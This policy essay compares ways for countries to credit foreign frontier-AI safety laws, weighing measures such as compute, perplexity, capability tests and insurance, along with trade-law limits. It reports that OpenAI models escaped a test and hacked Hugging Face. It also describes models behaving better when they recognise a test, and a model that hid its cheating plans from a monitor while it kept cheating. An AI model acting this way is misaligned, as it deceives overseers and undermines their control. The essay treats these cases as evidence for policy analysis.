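| EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10^25 operations | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Demand documents, run their own tests, restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
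| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Seek penalties, which rise for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Models from 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor for incidents; send the results to the ministry | Investigate, order a developer to stop or correct a violation, and impose small fines |

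AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the American state laws, also covers Illinois and describes all three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Most of these duties produce documents, test results and reports. The EU and South Korea also give officials powers to intervene. But no law in the table sets a pass mark, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a catastrophe. Under SB 53 the developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. Two developers could therefore both comply with the law while accepting quite different risks.

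An official could easily check whether a foreign law contains the same duties as the law at home, but it is much harder to tell how much safer those duties make anyone. In 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A foreign government that had compared SB 53 with its own law clause by clause could easily have missed the same gap.

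### Four questions to ask of a measure

A common measure would have to work roughly as tonnes do for carbon. It should rise and fall with the risk. Outsiders should be able to verify it, as accredited verifiers check a steel plant's emissions. Developers and governments shouldn't be able to improve the figure without improving safety. It should also mean the same thing in every country. The ratings here are rough judgements.

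| Measure | Tracks the risk? | Can an outsider verify it? | Hard to manipulate? | Same meaning everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Training compute | Weakly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Spending on safety | Weakly | Partly | No | No |
| Capability score | Partly | With access to the model | Partly | Only with a shared test |
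| Dangerous-capability and behaviour tests | Better than the others | With access to the model | Partly | Only with a shared method |
| Estimated probability of severe harm | It is the risk, if the estimate is right | No | No | No |
| Insurance premium | For ordinary harms | Yes | Partly | No |

### Training compute

Compute is the candidate most like a tonne of carbon dioxide. An arithmetic operation is the same in Seoul and Brussels, and an auditor can compare a developer's claim with its chips, electricity bills and computer logs. For the first stage of training, a common approximation is:

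**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU threshold but slightly below the threshold in California and South Korea.

But compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, and the relationship changes as developers find more efficient methods. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including the later stages of training, and often considerably fewer. Another commenter replies that the statement covers most, not all, of the models Anthropic released in 2026, and that the largest probably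 used more.

If the disclosure is right, some models at or near the frontier fall below the 10^26 threshold in California and South Korea. Legislators chose that threshold to single out the most powerful models, but it may no longer do so within a year or so of the laws taking effect.

Developers can also lower the training compute figure, for example through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. This can produce a capable model from a short training run. Whether the large model's compute counts towards the total depends on how the law defines that total.

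Compute is still useful for comparing which models two laws cover. If the group's tests start at 10^25 operations and a foreign law starts at 10^26, a model in between must take the group's tests but may not be covered by the foreign law at all. But a law that covers every large model can require very little of developers, so compute can't measure how strict a law is.

### Spending on safety

Governments could instead count the money or computing power that developers devote to safety. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *RTFB* (2026), SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would set minimum spending on safety and security. It would also limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI research and development.

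This measure looks most like the CBAM's deduction, because it is expressed in money and can be documented with receipts. But like a carbon-price equivalent based on cost, it gives more credit for spending more to get the same result.

Developers could also easily relabel other spending as "safety". Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful, but also makes it a better product. A developer that needed a larger safety figure could count the cost of this training as safety spending without changing what it does. An auditor could confirm that the developer spent the money, but would have trouble deciding whether it was for safety.

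Wage differences are a further difficulty. €10 million pays for 100 engineers at €100,000 a year, or 250 at €40,000. Adjusting for wages would help, but somebody would have to decide whether the engineers were equally good.

The share of computing power spent on safety avoids the wage problem, and computer logs would show when a project ran and how much computing power it used. But a developer can reverse the allocation overnight. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warn that companies could shift computing power back to capability research and cause a jump in progress. A carbon tax paid last year relates to steel already made, but last year's safety work is weaker evidence of what a developer will do with its chips next year.

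### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of measure, based on how capable a model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The paper includes OpenAI's own figures, which labs usually keep secret.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one, and:

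**perplexity = e^(average loss per token)**

If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, the average loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built a policy around the idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". The plan doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check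 compliance or set a penalty.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, is simple to calculate, and reflects gains from more efficient methods, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calling perplexity a natural metric to track and create limits around.

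Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

One is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by getting rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the figures from Anthropic's internal capability index for four OpenAI models:

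| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's own data also suggest that loss can miss gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from the later stages of training. A change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted this comparison. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity is more informative about recent models than it would have been a year earlier.

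Kaplan also argues that a developer could worsen its loss figure with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. It would pass any limit and could still be extremely capable. They think an auditor would catch anything so crude, but expect subtler tricks and some cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating.

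Kaplan's last objection is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen measure could therefore increase the risk it was supposed to limit.

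Perplexity doesn't mean the same thing at every company either. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 400. The first splits the passage into 200 tokens, so its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is about 7.4. The second splits it into 250 tokens, so its average loss is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5.0. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this, since both models have a loss of 0.4 per character. The figure would still depend on the test text and on whether a model had already been trained on it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set, which seems right.

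They support the proposal despite its faults because it would slow progress somewhat, and governments or companies could add further limits later. They worry that developers would keep inventing better training methods and, if the limit were lifted, use them all at once.

### Broader capability scores

Kaplan would prefer to add a score for the finished model, along with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such score. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method uses the pattern of results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they took different tests.

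Anthropic adapted this index for its own use and added many internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of technical notes on the organisation behind the index. A foreign regulator couldn't reproduce o3's score of 149 without Anthropic's private tests. The scale also has no natural unit, so a rise from 127 to 142.5 means the model got better, but not that it became 12% more dangerous.

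Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a well-known exam for AI models, dates from 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. By 2025 the best score was 90.2%, according to Understanding AI, an AI newsletter. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Once all the leading models reach that level, the test can't distinguish between them, and a treaty or law that named MMLU would need a new benchmark.

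Even a perfect capability score would measure the problem that safety rules address, not how well they address it. It is a bit like knowing how much steel a plant makes without knowing its emissions. Two countries may host equally capable models, one kept under strict security and close monitoring and the other free for anyone to download and modify. A capability score would help the group compare rules that limit capability, but none of the four laws in the table sets such a limit.

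### Tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour

Tests for particular dangers come closer to what the group wants to know. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes such a test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

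If 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points, so it can be hard to distinguish a model that helps a little from one that helps a lot. Novices in another country might also know more biology, which would change the result even with the same model.

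If the developer runs the same test before and after adding safeguards, the difference in results is an estimate of how much the safeguards help. This is the closest equivalent to measuring emissions, because a safer model gets credit whatever law or method made it safer. But it covers only the danger tested. Emissions from a cement kiln and a blast furnace can be added together in tonnes, but nobody knows how to add a reduction in a model's help with bioweapons to a reduction in its help with cyberattacks.

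An outsider needs access to the model and considerable skill to verify such results. A developer that wants a reassuring result can give the model poor tools or too little time and report that it couldn't do the task. The developer can also train the model to refuse the exact questions in the test. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but a foreign government may not accept the result of a test it can't see.

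The supply of auditors is another limit. California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the registry doesn't have to be fully working until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The CBAM, by contrast, could draw on firms that already checked emissions for the EU ETS.

Developers often use test results to argue that a model's risk is below some upper bound. If a model fails a hard hacking test, for example, it probably can't break into a well-defended network. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that this argument stops working as models pass the available tests. A model that passes them all might be just capable enough to do so, or far more capable than the tests can measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also warned that capability evaluations were "not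 on track for the role they are expected to play" in governing AI.

Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer's old model often attacks other people's software in a test. Its new model does so less often, but says more often that it is being tested. The new model may be better behaved in general, or it may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. A regulator needs to know how the model behaves the rest of the time, and the lower attack rate doesn't show that.

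*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem. In an experiment at OpenAI, researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A regulator who counted only admitted cheating would have recorded a large improvement, even though much of the change was in what the model disclosed.

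A steel plant's owner might falsify its records, but the furnace emits the same amount of carbon dioxide whether or not the verifier is watching. If a safety score earns market access, AI developers will train models partly to do well on it, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that this training could make the score less reliable.

### The probability of severe harm

In principle, the group could skip these substitutes and compare the risk itself. If one country's rules cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and another's cut it from 2% to 1.5%, the first country's rules reduce the risk twice as much. This measure would take into account safeguards as well as capability, and licences and inspections as well as tests.

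Nobody can check the estimates, though. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% if the yearly chance of one is 1%, and about 82% if it is 2%, so ten such years would hardly favour one estimate over the other. It would take about 227 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, and the technology changes in months.

Nuclear regulators do use probabilities of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works with a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. Engineers estimate how often such damage would occur by calculating which combinations of failures would cause it, using what they know from long experience about how often pumps and valves fail. AI researchers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and a model finding an unexpected way round a safeguard is a different sort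 of failure from a valve wearing out.

The estimate also depends on who makes it. A developer has a reason to report a low risk, and a government seeking credit has a reason to claim that its law reduced the risk a lot. The government must also estimate how risky the models would have been without the law. The steel standard had the same baseline problem, but for AI the present risk is uncertain too.

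Probability estimates can help officials organise their thinking and notice where they disagree. But they would be a poor basis for crediting foreign rules, because the credit would depend mostly on the assumptions of whoever produced the estimates.

### Insurance and liability

If AI developers had to buy insurance against severe harm, the premium would be a price, which AI safety otherwise lacks. An insurer has money at stake, so its estimate of the risk might be more careful than a developer's. None of the four laws in the table requires developers to buy this insurance.

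A market is developing for insurance against ordinary AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer specialist insurers cover errors such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong advice. Some mainstream insurers are moving away from covering such failures. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An insurer that has too little data to set a premium may prefer to exclude the risk.

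Catastrophes are much harder to insure than wrong advice. Suppose a policy pays out up to €50 million, and the model has a 1% chance each year of causing harm. The expected payout is €500,000 whether the harm is €50 million or €50 billion, so the premium would be about the same. A higher limit would make the premium reflect more of the potential harm, but insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the losses, and a single one might bankrupt them.

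Liability without insurance has a similar ceiling. A company worth €500 billion can't pay for €5 trillion of damage, so it has less reason to prevent damage beyond the first €500 billion.

Liability also varies with the law. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. Elsewhere they may have to prove negligence, and courts may award much more or much less. If the same model with the same safeguards were sold in two countries, an insurer could reasonably charge more in the one where courts award more. The premium would then depend more on how easy it is to sue than on how well the country's AI safety rules work.

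## Ways to credit a foreign AI safety regime

A group of countries can decide how to treat foreign AI rules without a perfect measure of safety. The carbon case suggests four options. The group could give foreign rules no credit, test each model regardless of the law it was developed under, judge whether the foreign rules do the same job as its own, or create a payment that it can deduct. Several writers on AI have borrowed ideas from carbon markets, but no published proposal seems to apply the CBAM's crediting rule to AI, so these options are inferences.

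An invented developer shows how they differ. Suppose that anyone who sells a highly capable model in the group's countries must:

- publish a safety plan
- report serious incidents within 72 hours
- have an independent body test the model before release
- obey officials who order it to halt a release

The developer's home law requires a published safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. It doesn't require outside testing, and officials can fine the developer but can't stop a release.

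This home law is close to California's SB 53. An earlier draft of that bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the enacted version omits this requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Even that auditor would only have checked whether the developer followed its own plan.

### Give no credit

The EU AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models. Its rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, and most developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act has no procedure for declaring another country's rules on these models equivalent. For some other AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems, the EU can sign agreements that let foreign bodies carry out the required checks, but only against EU rules.

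Under this design, the hypothetical developer must meet all four of the group's requirements. It can reuse its existing safety plan if the plan contains everything the group wants, but it gets no credit for having followed the law at home.

The CBAM treats the cost of ordinary performance standards in much the same way. The approach is simple and even-handed, and officials never have to judge a friendly government's laws. It may also be cheaper for AI than for steel, because an outside test costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. If the test costs €5 million and the model earns €500 million a year in the group's countries, the test costs 1% of one year's revenue.

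The developer isn't paying for the same test twice, because its home law requires no outside test, but a developer from a country with good testing rules would be. If ten markets each required their own €5 million test, that second developer would spend €50 million to learn roughly the same thing ten times. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the international body for electrical standards forbids duplicate testing under its certification schemes, partly to stop countries from using tests as a political weapon.

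The larger problem is that a foreign government gets no trade benefit from adopting good rules, and the group may need that government's help. A developer's home regulator can visit its offices and question its staff, while the group's officials mostly have to rely on threatening to close their market.

### Test the model and ignore the law

The CBAM charges for measured emissions, regardless of which law reduced them. The group could likewise admit any model that passes its tests, whatever the law in the developer's home country.

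An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, proposes something similar for Chinese models. The US would let them onto its market if they passed tests of whether they pose cybersecurity risks, could help make biological weapons or could escape human control. According to the article, passing wouldn't guarantee safety but would make the risk manageable.

The hypothetical developer would have to get its model tested and could sell it if it passed. Its safety plan would earn no direct credit, but it might have made the model safer and so more likely to pass.

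This design is the fairest to a careful developer from a country with weak rules, and it gives no advantage to a developer whose government has strong laws but doesn't enforce them. One weakness is that AI tests are much less reliable than emissions measurements, but even a perfect test would not be enough. A steel plant has already released its emissions by the time the steel reaches the border, whereas a model does most of its harm after the test, when users find ways around its safeguards, thieves copy it or the developer changes it. The group would therefore still need someone to report incidents and someone able to act on them.

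A developer could also sell a version with strict safeguards in the group's countries and a less restricted version elsewhere, just as a steelmaker might send its cleanest steel to the EU. A criminal abroad could then use the less restricted version to attack the group's hospitals.

The most capable model may not be for sale, so a test at the point of sale would miss it. California's SB 53 covers internal use as well, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

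### Credit rules that do the same job

Under this design, the group lists what a foreign regime must achieve and accepts any means of achieving it. The list might require that someone independent test dangerous models, that an authority learn of serious incidents quickly, and that someone be able to halt a release. One country could use licences and another inspections. The United States took this approach when it revised its shrimp rules, and regulators do something similar when they issue comparability findings.

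In the best-known proposal of this kind for AI, Trager and colleagues call for a new International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would check whether a country had put agreed minimum standards into law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also assess results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it rates countries against 11 outcomes in the fight against money laundering.

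Participating countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export AI chips to those countries. A stronger version would certify only countries that impose these restrictions themselves. Countries would then enforce the rules by default, and stopping would take political effort.

Trager and colleagues model their proposal on aviation. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and US officials can ban all of a country's airlines if its supervision falls short. For AI, they would give governments some choice over how to meet the standards, although the example they sketch is quite specific. It requires licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the firms that train them and for large data centres.

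Later proposals differ mainly in what they offer countries or developers for joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in a shared system of frontier regulation. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) would instead attach a standard label to the AI system that could serve as proof of compliance across borders. But the label would cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so it would provide little information about severe risks.

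Some evidence suggests that comparing laws by function is practical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. A clause-by-clause comparison would therefore reject many of them for differences that may not matter. But a group that asked only whether a law addresses each function would approve almost all of them.

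The hypothetical developer's home regime should fail, because it provides neither independent testing nor a way to halt a release. ARI, an American advocacy group, makes a related complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wants developers to have a duty not to release models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, so that the public has some recourse if developers release them anyway.

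If the group refuses recognition, the developer must meet all four requirements, as if its country had no AI law. But recognition depends on a single judgment, and a sympathetic official might decide that published plans and large fines can replace outside testing. The developer could then sell an untested model without doing anything more.

### Credit one duty at a time

SB 53 contains a way to avoid this. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept federal rules in place of the state's rules on incident reporting. The federal rules must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but they don't have to require reports to California.

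A developer that wants to use this option tells the office, and then complies with the state's reporting rule to the extent that it meets the federal one. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw its approval if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

The provision even lets the office accept federal guidance, which developers can normally ignore. Once a developer chooses to follow the guidance instead of the state's rule, California can penalise it for breaching the guidance. A group of countries could do the same with foreign rules that are sensible but poorly enforced.

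The provision covers only federal rules and only one duty. The group could extend the method to foreign countries and to each of its own requirements:

| The group's requirement | Home law | Credit | What the developer must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Same duty | Full | Nothing |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Reports within 15 days | Partial | Report sooner, and to the group as well |
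| Independent test before release | No such duty | None | Commission a test |
| Obey an order to halt a release | Fines only | None | Accept such orders in the group's countries |

The developer has to report to the group as well because its home regulator may not pass reports on. SB 53, for example, lets California send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not expressly to foreign regulators. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. Unless the developer sent its own copy, the group might see only the anonymised yearly summary that California must publish from 2027.

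Duty-by-duty credit is the most promising middle course. A country's developers benefit from each good rule it adopts, even before its whole regime has passed an assessment. A mistake also does less damage. If the group wrongly credits the incident reports, for example, it still gets the outside test.

But the duties aren't entirely separate. Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan not to release a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon. Without an outside test, nobody independent knows whether the developer kept that promise, so the plan is worth less than in a country that also required outside testing. The group could deal with this by asking its tester to check the model against the plan.

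The method also works best when foreign laws divide duties in roughly the same way as the group's. If a country relies on resident inspectors, officials still have to decide whether an inspector's work can replace the test, the power to halt a release, or both. The method also requires more decisions: 80 instead of 20 if the group assesses four duties in 20 countries.

### Create a payment and deduct it

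The group could copy the CBAM more directly by charging for risk and deducting what the developer paid elsewhere. Suppose it charges €10 million a year for each highly capable model. The invented developer would pay the full amount, because its home country charges nothing. Its safety plan and incident reports wouldn't reduce the bill, just as the steel plant got no deduction for the cleaner equipment it had to buy. If its government introduced a €4 million fee, the group would collect €6 million.

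As with the CBAM, the deduction gives foreign governments a reason to charge a fee of their own. A fee can also pay for inspectors and testing. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make this one of their three main arguments for taxing AI, and point out that tax offices already know how to collect and audit payments. But they warn that AI harms are hard to measure and that companies may move to avoid the tax. They see taxes as a supplement to other AI rules.

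Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, comes closest to putting a price on safety. Developers would need tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. With a multiplier of 0.8, a run that used 100 units of compute would need 80 permits. With a multiplier of 1.5, it would need 150. (The multipliers here are invented.)

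The compute is easy to count, but the multiplier depends on the same uncertain tests as the second design. Christoph suggests that countries recognise one another's audits, but doesn't propose a border charge or a deduction for permits bought abroad.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses the term "AI leakage" for companies moving abroad to avoid paying for computing allowances. Bornstein and Bedi would prevent it by giving the allowances away, as the EU did for steelmakers long before the CBAM. They want to make AI more energy-efficient and help smaller companies compete, so their scheme wouldn't reward a developer for a safer model.

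A tax on AI use would avoid the need for a deduction if every country taxed only use by its own users, because no developer would pay twice on the same use. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the text a model processes or produces in the country where the customer is billed, so moving a data centre abroad wouldn't reduce the tax.

A fee on the model itself is harder to credit than a carbon tax. Each tonne of steel goes to one buyer, but a developer can sell the same model everywhere at once. If ten markets each deducted the whole €4 million paid at home, the developer would save €40 million after paying €4 million. The group would have to deduct only its share of the fee, perhaps based on revenue. If it provided 30% of the developer's revenue, it would deduct €1.2 million.

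Accounting for refunds could give unsafe developers more credit than safe ones. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that developers would get back with interest if their model caused no safety issues. If the group subtracted refunds from the deduction, as the CBAM does, a safe developer would earn no credit because it got its deposit back, while one whose model caused an accident would earn full credit for the deposit it lost.

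Compulsory insurance would be easier to credit if the group counted the amount of cover instead of the premium. A developer with €50 million of suitable cover at home could buy another €150 million to meet a €200 million requirement. The group wouldn't have to work out whether a premium was low because the model was safe or because the insurer charged too little for the risk, but it would have to check that the policy covered harm in its own countries.

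The main problem with this design is that a developer can pay and still sell a dangerous model. That is acceptable for carbon dioxide, because one more tonne does little damage and money can partly compensate for it. Neither is true of a catastrophe, so the group would probably need to require the outside test regardless of what the developer paid.

### When a government keeps its rules secret

The group can't verify that a foreign regime is good if it can't read the rules. For example, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

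Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports receiving 132 pages of records from the government in September, but says almost nobody knows what the framework contains. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents in a letter dated 30 October, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, says the withheld records include the seven-page framework itself.

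A foreign official can't tell whether the framework makes models safer, though it may if it requires demanding tests and developers follow it closely. A court reviewing the official's decision would have nothing to check. A regime like this can therefore get credit under the third design, or under duty-by-duty credit, only as a favour.

As with the CBAM's default values, the lack of evidence needn't be final. The group could give a country's unpublished regime no credit and still let that country's developers submit their models for testing. The developers could do this without persuading their government to release anything.

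Some secrecy is justified. For example, publishing the exact questions in a biological weapons test might help people build the weapons. But a government can keep the questions secret and still publish who does the testing, which dangers they test for and what happens if a model fails.

Trager and colleagues expect governments with leading AI companies to withhold some technical information even when sharing it would benefit everyone. They suggest copying nuclear inspectors, who accept private briefings from intelligence services but check the information for themselves. This might satisfy officials in closely allied countries, but it would be less convincing to anyone excluded from the briefings, including a developer whose country had published its rules and been refused recognition.

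### What trade law says about recognition

If a WTO panel treated access to an AI model as a service, the main treaty would be the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article VII allows a country to recognise requirements that a service supplier has met, or licences it has obtained, in another country. The recognition can be through an agreement or on the country's own initiative.

If the group recognises one country's regime by agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar agreement. If it recognises the regime on its own initiative, it must give them an adequate opportunity to show that their requirements deserve recognition too. It may not use recognition as "a means of discrimination between countries" or as a disguised restriction on trade.

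Article VII therefore allows the third design and duty-by-duty credit, but makes it risky to reserve them for political allies. The group would reduce that risk if it published its criteria, let any country apply and gave reasons for refusing. A government that refused to disclose its rules would find it hard to complain, because it would have turned down the opportunity to show that they were good enough.

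The reach of Article VII is less clear. It concerns standards for authorising, licensing or certifying service suppliers, so it fits a licence for a developer better than a test of a particular model. Testing every model the same way would raise fewer questions of unequal recognition, but a foreign developer could still argue that the test was unnecessary or harder for foreign firms to pass. Some GATS duties apply only to services a country has listed in its commitments, and most of those lists date from the 1990s.

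GATS has exceptions similar to those in the treaty on goods. Article XIV allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

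Trager and colleagues think AI trade restrictions would probably pass this test if they reduced risk effectively and followed internationally agreed standards. This is plausible for their proposal because it creates such standards. A small group of countries acting on its own would have a weaker case, especially if it banned models from a country when testing them would have been enough.

The closest precedent is probably Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to American laws that stopped foreign companies from taking bets over the internet. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. But it found the United States hadn't shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. The group would face the same problem if it demanded outside tests from foreign developers but let its own skip them.

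The Appellate Body also rejected the idea that the United States should have negotiated with Antigua first, because the outcome of talks is uncertain and so they aren't an alternative measure. The group might therefore be able to act before talks succeed, although the shrimp dispute shows that negotiating with some countries and ignoring others can count as discrimination.

GATS also has a security exception for action a country considers necessary for its essential security interests. The most relevant part applies in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". WTO panels have held that similar wording in the treaty on goods doesn't leave the decision entirely to the country concerned, so the group couldn't rely on just calling AI a security matter.

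### Will governments adopt rules just to earn the credit?

Credit for AI rules could encourage governments to adopt rules that do little, just as the CBAM gives them a reason to adopt carbon prices that plants hardly pay. If the group credits only a risk fee, governments will introduce risk fees, possibly with generous exemptions. If it credits only laws with a testing duty, governments may set up a testing body that approves every model.

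Rewarding only one form of rule can be reasonable when there is good evidence for it, and economists had studied carbon pricing for decades before the CBAM began to spread it. Nobody has comparable evidence about the best way to regulate frontier AI, so there is more to lose if every country copies the same law. A country that tried resident inspectors might find that they work better than tests, but its developers would get no trade benefit if only tests earned credit.

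This favours judging foreign rules by their function. The usual objection is that a broad test encourages leniency, because officials can nearly always find a reason to call an ally's rules good enough. The EU's repeated approval of American privacy rules supports that objection, but the American fisheries decisions show that a functional test can also be strict.

The FATF's record could support either side. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The rise could mean that governments improved their laws a great deal, or that they learned what assessors want to see. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the compliance figures.

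A narrow rule doesn't prevent leniency either. An official who wants to please an ally can accept a worthless testing body as easily as a vague claim that the ally's laws are equivalent. Whether anyone checks the official's decisions matters more than how narrow the rule is.

The group could do this by retesting some of the models a recognised country has approved. Suppose a fifth of the models a lenient regulator approves would fail the group's own test. If the group retested ten, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. With only three, the chance would fall to 49%, and many countries may not produce more than three highly capable models in a year. For those countries, the group would also need to read the regulator's test reports and check whether the regulator had ever told a developer to wait.
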